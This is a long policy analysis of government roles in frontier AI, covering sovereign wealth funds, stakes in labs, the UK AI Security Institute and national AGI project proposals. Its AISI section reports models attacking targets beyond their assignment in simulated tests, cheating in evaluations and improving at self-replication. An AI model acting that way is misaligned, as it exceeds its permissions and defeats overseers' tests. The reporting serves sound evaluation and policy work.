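Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would hold $7 trillion of shares and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic works, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is misleading because, although the government wouldn't have paid for its shares, a fund that owns half of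 a company bears half of any fall in its value, and the payments to households would shrink too.

The bill would reach beyond frontier AI research to data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, according to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Google seems unlikely to manage that. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create an entirely new regulatory regime as well as a tax. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

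Trump has been friendly to the general idea but hasn't committed to it. In June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and that he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics. In an interview with TIME published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that". In November he said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia but hadn't raised the idea, according to TASS's *Trump says US could acquire stake in Nvidia*.

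### What 5% of OpenAI would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which made a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion. By autumn, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A 5% stake would be worth $70 billion at that valuation.

Federal agencies requested about $3.3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025. The stake would be worth almost 13 times that amount at the first valuation and 21 times at the second. Stanford HAI's broader count of federal AI awards came to $5.9 billion in 2024, and the stake would be worth about 7 or 12 times that.

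This comparison overstates what the stake could fund, because research spending recurs every year and a stake can only be sold once. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders proposes for his fund, it would have $2.1 billion to $3.5 billion a year to spend. At the higher valuation, that could roughly double the federal AI research budget. Divided among Americans instead, it would be only $6 to $10 per person a year.

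The fund would probably have to sell shares to raise even that, because companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. OpenAI's internal documents project a loss of $14 billion in 2026 and $44 billion in total from 2023 to 2029, according to Fortune (2026), citing The Information.

### What a shareholder can control

A non-voting share gives its owner only a claim on profits. A voting share also lets its owner vote on directors and major decisions such as mergers. With 5% of the votes, the government could influence a close vote but not most others. A seat on the board gives more influence, because directors choose the chief executive and see the company's plans. But a director has one vote among several, and generally has to act in the company's interest even if the government nominated them.

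A "golden share" is different because its power doesn't depend on its size. The US government got one in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and can use it to veto factory closures and certain other decisions. A golden share in OpenAI could in principle include a veto over releasing a model that had failed a safety test. No one is reported to have proposed this.

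Sanders's fund would have half the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders. A seven-member commission, with one seat for an AI safety expert, would cast the fund's votes. But shareholders don't normally vote on whether to train or release a model. The commission would have to work through the directors it helped elect, which is slow, and it couldn't elect its own candidates without support from other shareholders.

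None of these arrangements would have the US government build AI itself, as Abu Dhabi's government does. The most useful right for alignment might be access to information, so that officials could learn about dangerous behaviour in a model that a company uses only internally. The Intel deal specifically excludes information rights, so copying it would give the government a financial interest in AI companies without any more information about what they are doing.

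### Whether an owner would regulate less strictly

Suppose Congress considers requiring several months of safety testing before each release, and investors expect the law to reduce OpenAI's value by 10%. If the government owned 5% of a $1.4 trillion company, the law would cost it $7 billion, or about two years of federal AI research funding. If Sanders's fund existed and every company in it lost 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller payment immediately but might never know about an accident the testing prevented.

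Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports limited public stakes but takes this danger seriously. He suggests that a company might give up a small stake as "political insurance" against antitrust cases or harsher regulation. He proposes putting the shares in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI, with capped or suspended voting rights and no special power over model outputs. The companies would get no exemption from safety or liability rules.

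A separate fund would help somewhat, since an official deciding whether to block a model wouldn't also be responsible for the fund's returns. Limiting the fund's votes would protect the company from political interference, which matters if a government might want a model to favour its own views. But it wouldn't reduce the incentive for lax regulation, because a strict rule would lower the value of non-voting shares as much as voting ones. The president and Congress would still control the rules and get the credit for the dividends.

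A better defense of public ownership is that the government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it has always had a financial interest in the companies it regulates, yet it regulates many of them strictly. It would also bear much of the cost of an AI disaster, and 5% of one company's shares is small by comparison. Both points are right, but a tax applies to every profitable company, while a stake in OpenAI would give the government a reason to prefer OpenAI to a competitor. OpenAI is also losing money, so its shares would be worth far more to the government today than its taxes.

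There is little evidence on how government shares in AI companies work out, since the proposals are so new. The Intel deal is mildly worrying because the government gave up some of its power to hold Intel to its promises in order to make its investment more permanent. It had earlier given Intel $2.2 billion in grants with conditions that let it reclaim money or share in profits, and it removed those conditions when it became a shareholder.

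Trump opposed regulation in his TIME interview and added, "We're making a lot of money with that industry", according to News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). Government shares can't explain his view, because the government owns none in the leading developers and he had already rejected heavier AI testing in May. Less regulation also isn't always worse. A government that owned part of Anthropic might have hesitated before suspending Claude Fable 5, and hesitating would have been sensible.

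Sanders's commission would face this conflict because its official goals include both public safety and financial solvency. A long pause in training could improve safety but hurt the commission's finances. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund has a small advantage here because it would also invest in companies that use AI. A safety rule that hurt AI developers would therefore affect it less than it would a fund that held only their shares.

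Whether Congress passes strict safety rules before or after a fund receives its shares matters more than the voting rights attached to those shares. If the rules come first, share prices will already reflect their cost when the fund receives its shares, so nobody will have to vote to make the fund poorer. If the fund comes first, every later safety rule will look like a cut to the public's savings.

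### National champions and Sarvam AI

A government can also promote companies without owning them. On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The aim was to help American companies beat Chinese ones abroad. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists faster export licences, help with foreign operations and federal financing among the possible benefits.

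Under the programme it announced, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms including Microsoft and IBM, to offer packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* explains that the government helps the chosen groups with marketing but does not guarantee sales. The government gets no shares in return.

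Still, the label shows how hard it would be to separate Kalash's roles. The Commerce Department promotes AI exports, tests new models through CAISI and took Fable 5 off the market in June. Its secretary also pushed for the Intel stake. If Anthropic became a national champion, one part of the government would recommend Claude to foreign ministries while another kept it out of the Pentagon as a supply-chain risk.

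India's government supports domestic AI companies with money and compute through the IndiaAI Mission, and might take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in exchange. Kalash thinks the principle matters more than the size of the stake, because a state that helps create a company's value can reasonably ask for some of it. South Korea's planned frontier project follows similar reasoning. This case for public shares is stronger than the one for OpenAI, which got most of its money from private investors. The risk is that Indian ministries will choose Sarvam's models over better ones to protect the investment.

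### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the first company focused on frontier AI to do so. It sold shares at $83 each, and they ended the day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other companies brought the total to over $107 billion.

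A stock market listing makes it easier for the government to buy a stake in an AI company but harder to get one for free. At its first closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, so 5% would cost roughly $88 billion, nearly three times the total for the government's 43 deals. If the company donated new shares, it would dilute everyone who had just bought in, including pension funds, and some of them would probably sue. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders couldn't easily donate their own shares instead, because together they own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

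A public share price would also make the cost of safety decisions visible immediately. If the government suspended another Claude model, investors would see within minutes how much money they had lost, and the government could be one of those investors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Keeping that promise will be expensive, because Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, about 11 times what it received from the offering, and needs to sell a great deal of Claude to pay for it.

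## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government and pays for alignment research, but it doesn't build frontier models. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), its parent department. It relies on companies, most of them American, to share those models voluntarily. This arrangement has probably helped alignment a little, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models.

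The institute tries to give the British government expert knowledge of AI systems that the government didn't make. This matters for the balance between states and companies, even though Britain isn't competing with the United States and China to build the best model.

### Money and staff

The government created the institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), ten other countries, including France and Japan, have followed the UK in setting up similar bodies, often with British help.

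The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million, an eighth as much, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IFP estimates CAISI's funding at $15 million, which would be about a sixth. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years' funding at the existing rate, but it isn't clear how many years it has to cover.

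The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it pays less than the private sector. Geoffrey Irving, an early recruit who had led research teams at both companies, became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that work on coordination was important and under-resourced. Staff also get priority access to public supercomputers and see some models before almost anyone else, attractions that a university can't match.

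### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement that lets the institute use a developer's model before release. The institute's testers, like CAISI's, sometimes get a version with some of its safety software switched off.

The testers then try the model on tasks in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and working without supervision. The institute has written a program for this called Inspect, which gives a model a task, records what it does and scores the result. Anyone can use Inspect, and several other national institutes do, so they can more easily repeat one another's tests. When the testers find a weakness, they tell the developer, which decides what to do about it. The institute publishes some of the results.

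One of the institute's cyber tests is a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

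That test measured ability, because the testers had told the model to attack. A later test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives better evidence about alignment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, by tampering with software that others relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, so ordinary users would be less likely to see this behaviour. Still, Astra, the more capable model, was more than four times as likely to exceed its instructions, which is worrying.

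These numbers depend on how the testers run the tests. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, because a model may get further with more compute. It added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A criminal or a foreign government might spend more on an attack than the institute spent on testing for it. The institute also reported that month that it had found models cheating in its evaluations. A model that cheats can score highly without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

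The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first broad summary and covered two years of testing. Success rates on tests of self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Developers can therefore rely less on models being unable to copy themselves, though the results don't show that a model would try to do so without being asked.

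The institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test models whose weights are public. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These comparisons help in judging which country is ahead and in setting safety policy. If the gap stays this short, restrictions on a dangerous closed model give defenders only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a similar one.

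### Whether the tests change what companies release

Developers seem to fix some of the weaknesses the institute finds. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the testing had identified many weaknesses in models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* claims that companies fix such weaknesses before their models are widely used.

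The institute's figures fit this claim. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier. But developers also employ their own testers and hire private ones, so the improvement can't be attributed to the institute alone. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested, including the better-protected ones.

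Evidence of a larger effect is hard to find. There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a model because of the institute's results. The institute helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June, but Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of them. It also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the results appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have privately changed Astra in response to the tests, but if so, the public has no way of knowing how much.

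The fixes the government describes mostly concern misuse, as the American reviews of new models did. Some of the institute's newer work is closer to alignment. One of its teams now tests the systems AI companies use to monitor models they run internally, which could help with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

The institute's effect on the British government is easier to see. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted the G20 countries to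 agree on AI principles in 2027, when Britain leads the group (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A prime minister would probably take such a warning more seriously from his own officials who had tested the models than from outside researchers.

### The loss of access in September 2026

Anthropic didn't give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying only a set of American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

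On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet, but the delay left Britain less time to secure its own systems.

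Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. They seem to have counted from Politico's report to a newspaper report of the reversal on 11 October, so the restriction may have lasted longer. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't list them all. It is therefore unclear whether the institute ever got access to Mythos 5.1.

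The way Britain regained access shows how informal the arrangement is. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives to talk. When reporters asked whether the agreement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

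### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers around the world, with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, charities, and companies such as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. A government body organised the fund, but some of the money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

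More than 800 teams applied for grants. The institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their proposals and chose 60 with advice from outside experts. The average grant works out at about £450,000, and researchers could also get computing time and advice from the institute's alignment team.

The projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to inspect, and LawZero is training the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including systems designed to forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the procedure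 that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With current procedures, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Their procedure's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and they want to test whether this lets them steer training away from misaligned solutions.

The grants are a sensible use of public money, because some of the ideas they fund could take years to help a company sell anything, if they work at all. It is too early to judge the grants by their results.

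It is harder to say whether £27 million is a lot, because the leading developers don't seem to publish what they spend on alignment. OpenAI's contribution was roughly $7 million, or about 0.05% of the $14 billion it expected to lose in 2026. The AI Safety Fund, a joint fund of developers and philanthropists, had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Alignment Project, at roughly $35 million, is more than three times as large.

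Private philanthropy has already overtaken both. Researchers from the institute's alignment team helped start Resolution, a non-profit that hopes to find stronger evidence that an AI system is aligned before anyone trains it. Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and need for compute (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). It may therefore get more than four times as much as all 60 of the institute's projects combined. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research, apparently Resolution. The state made a real contribution by helping these researchers work together, but it didn't keep them at the institute.

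The government's own commitment looks less steady. In February the institute said that it would open applications for a second round in the summer. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. Research groups can't easily hire people for several years of work when funding plans change within months.

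Cavanaugh and Camilleri would keep the institute out of research funding altogether, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that nobody else can. Their concern is fair when it comes to the months staff spend improving other people's proposals. But few other public funders could tell a promising alignment proposal from a bad one, and the staff who test models know which problems are still unsolved. The institute could choose the projects and leave a research council to manage the grants.

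### Independence, security and the law

The institute doesn't sell AI and belongs to neither of the two countries competing to lead in it, so it has less reason than a developer to play down a problem. Still, it depends on the companies it tests. They can refuse it access to their models, they help pay for its alignment grants, and some of its staff used to work for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in model credits to a separate British biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

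A body in this position might soften its findings or withhold the worst ones. The Astra results and the November letter suggest the institute hasn't become timid, since neither was good publicity for the companies. But outsiders can't see what it chose not to publish, so this evidence is only partly reassuring.

The move towards security is a more gradual problem. The institute clearly remained interested in alignment after changing its name, since the Alignment Project began five months later, but most of the money is now going elsewhere. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £415 million for AI security in the October Budget, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. The remaining £120 million goes to the institute, which may spend some of it on alignment. Ministers have an obvious reason to prefer cyber defence after an AI-assisted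 attack forced the welfare ministry to take services offline in November. Alignment funding is harder to defend to voters because they wouldn't see the harm it prevented.

A law could make the institute's access to models somewhat more secure. Parliament could require developers to let the institute test a model before selling it in Britain. A company could respond by delaying its British launch, and the law would be hard to apply to a model used only inside the company's American offices. If the US government forbade the company to share a model, Britain could keep the model off the British market but couldn't force the company to hand it over. A developer compelled to give access might also supply only the finished product, without the help from engineers or the versions with safeguards removed that make the present tests informative. A legal minimum with voluntary cooperation on top would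 still be better than the present system, because a company that wanted British customers could no longer refuse testing.

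## A single government project to build AGI

A national project would combine AGI development into one effort directed by one government. Supporters often compare it to the Manhattan Project. An advisory body to the US Congress recommended such a project in 2024, but the government hadn't started one by early December 2026. The project would put the US government in charge of work that companies now lead, mainly so that the United States could reach AGI before China. It could also end the race between American companies, which might leave more time for alignment, but it could make the race with China worse.

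### The proposal since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of this idea in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to overtake people within a few years, and predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would respond by bringing the leading laboratories into one programme, which he called "The Project".

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

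*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says the government could create a project by nationalising the companies, starting its own laboratory or forming a partnership with industry. It notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP a year at their peak. The same share of today's GDP of roughly $30 trillion would be about $150 billion a year, or about half of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. A new state laboratory on that budget would struggle to outspend the companies, so a serious project would probably have to absorb them or take their compute.

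The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might allow the second option. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it also lets the president direct scarce supplies to defence work. If the project took most of the available AI chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would still belong to their shareholders. Whether the Act allows this is disputed.

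The proposal had little official support in late 2026. President Trump had ruled out nationalising the leading companies, and the Genesis Mission, though presented as comparable to the Manhattan Project, did not aim to build AGI. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign misuse and fraud. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the time that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*.

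In the spring, Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model revived calls from outside government for nationalisation. Adam Thierer rejects them in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical methods to support. The worry is fair, since Japan's ministry and DARPA both backed specialised computers in the 1980s. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction.

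Some of the politicians most alarmed by AI don't want a state project either. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

### Soft nationalization and an allied partnership

The researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the US government was more likely to gain control of AI companies gradually, which they called soft nationalization. Officials might begin by monitoring a company, then restrict its customers, set security rules for its staff, direct some of its compute and perhaps buy shares. They would add measures as their national security fears grew, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

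This argument depends on the difference between owning a company and controlling it. A government worried about cyberweapons needs a say over who can use a model to make them. It gains little by also owning the company's customer-service chatbot, and it would have to compensate the shareholders.

The events of 2026 fit this description quite well. The government restricted Claude Fable 5, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and discussed taking a stake in OpenAI, but it did not take over a laboratory. The effect of soft nationalization on alignment depends on what the government demands. An order to test models before companies use them internally would help, while pressure to release a military model quickly could do harm. Soft nationalization also leaves several companies racing unless the government makes all of them follow the same safety rules.

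A second alternative would include other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together at highly secure sites. They would begin with a pilot project, increase its funding if it worked, bring in the remaining American and allied projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. The partnership would operate alongside an international inspection agency, and countries without approved safety rules couldn't import advanced chips.

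Belfield thinks a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country, and less threatening to others. He also expected training to become too expensive for almost any company. A run in 2030 might use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and need 5 gigawatts of power, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This argument now looks weaker, because Anthropic alone has already committed a sum on that scale to computing.

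Trust is another difficulty. The White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a government that hesitates to let an ally examine models is unlikely to build them jointly with that ally soon. Belfield himself says that the institutions he describes could take years or decades to create.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI development to companies but let the whole world invest in them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes one version with a single American company, "AGI Corp", and another with several competing companies. He doesn't choose between them.

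In his example, anyone in the world could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes, and founders and other key parties might hold shares with 1,000. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing or even developing a dangerous model, but would promise not to seize the company.

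Investors would need a reason to believe that promise. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and, more radically, a shared off switch. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the company's American data centres, which would keep running only while enough signals arrived. Shutting them down would take most of the group acting together. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to this for a technology it considered vital to defence.

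Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for current share ownership. The difference is small, and both distributions are very unequal. Someone with no savings would have no more say in AGI Corp than a foreigner would have in an American project, unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

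The stronger argument is that a foreign government with a stake in the leading company would lose less if that company reached AGI first, so it would have slightly less reason to take risks to get there first itself. Bostrom admits that this wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own programmes. Profits from American AI wouldn't protect China from an American military advantage, and the US government could still refuse to let China buy the best models.

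The present system already partly resembles this proposal, and the resemblance has grown since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Bostrom's practical advice is therefore mostly to avoid nationalisation.

### How one project could help alignment

Competing companies find it hard to keep their own safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Anthropic's policy, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer is overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and wouldn't lose customers by pausing when it reached it. But a law could set the same threshold for every American company without merging them, and neither approach would bind China.

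A single project could also delay a model for longer without being overtaken. Suppose the best American laboratory is two months ahead of the next American one and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. The leading laboratory can delay a model for only two months before its domestic rival passes it. If all the American laboratories merged, the combined project could delay for up to six months before a Chinese laboratory passed it. Bostrom accepts that this matters if alignment teams need time at a critical stage.

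The UK AI Security Institute's tests of open Chinese models suggest that a six-month lead is plausible. A delay that long would help if alignment were nearly solved, but Barnett and Scher think that understanding how to control very advanced AI well could take decades. A project meant to win a race might also use its lead to go faster.

The security case for a single project is strong in one respect. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably keep out criminal gangs. But the state can help companies with security without taking over their research. A single project would also give spies one target, and Soviet agents obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project despite its army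 guards.

The most distinctive benefit of a single project is the power to stop development. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to prepare for a global halt, strongly oppose a national race to AGI. They concede, however, that a halt would be easier to arrange with fewer developers, and that a project that found its work too dangerous could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. But whoever controls the project could also refuse to stop. A government that is the developer would have to restrain itself, whereas a regulator ordering five companies to pause has no product of its own to protect.

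### How one project could harm alignment

A secret project would lose outside critics. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by retraining a commercial OpenAI model, which they couldn't have done with a classified one. Defenders can answer that companies also keep their newest models private, and that a project could give independent experts security clearances. Those experts could find flaws but couldn't publish them, so other researchers couldn't check the results or warn voters.

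The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman didn't learn of it while he was vice president.

Military aims would probably come first. Barnett and Scher expect that a national project might seek a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no other country could resist it. Engineers who had to deliver cyberweapons by a deadline would have less time to study whether their models were honest. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes putting civilians in charge of oversight, as the government partly did in 1945, when it set up the Interim Committee to advise on nuclear energy. But the physicists on its scientific panel could only advise, and many of their colleagues disagreed with them about using the bomb on Japan.

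Companies work for the military too, so private ownership doesn't guarantee peaceful aims, but a company can refuse. Anthropic faced serious consequences for refusing in 2026, but it could still explain its reasons in public and sue, which a department inside a national project could not do.

The most serious objection is that AGI would give enormous power to the few officials who controlled it. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, policing and military work, making it easier to seize power. Keeping the company that builds AGI separate from the government gives each some ability to block the other, which he calls a "dual veto".

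Supporters of a single project can reply that private AI already concentrates power, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a good argument against leaving companies alone but a weaker one for merging them with the state, because a president who controlled the only AGI would have new ways to influence the next election.

Barnett and Scher compare these dangers by rating a national project against a world much like today's, in which companies compete under light regulation:

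| Danger | National project | Companies with light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by terrorists and others | Low | High |
| War between major powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar | High | Medium |

These are the judgements of two researchers who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe by default, so they shouldn't be read as measurements. Still, the researchers don't rate a government project as any better on loss of control, the danger closest to alignment. In their view, a project would stop dangerous models from spreading but not end the rush to build them.

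### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied how competition affects safety using a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- The number of teams is *n*.
- A team's capability, *c*, is how good it is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
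- A team's safety level, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team chooses its own.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a safety level *s* and a score of *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works safely with probability equal to the team's own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

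In an example with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Beating its rival is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.8, so the expected gain is 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by 0.01, for an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival does the same.

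They stop at 0.5, where the gain from another small cut is also 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the added risk from the same small cut lowers a team's expected payoff by just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until their safety level reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In general, the teams choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

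If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes larger risks to catch up. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* = 1. The second team can win by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's, and it will do so whenever that leaves it any chance of success. The leader must therefore cut its safety to 0.2. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

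Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

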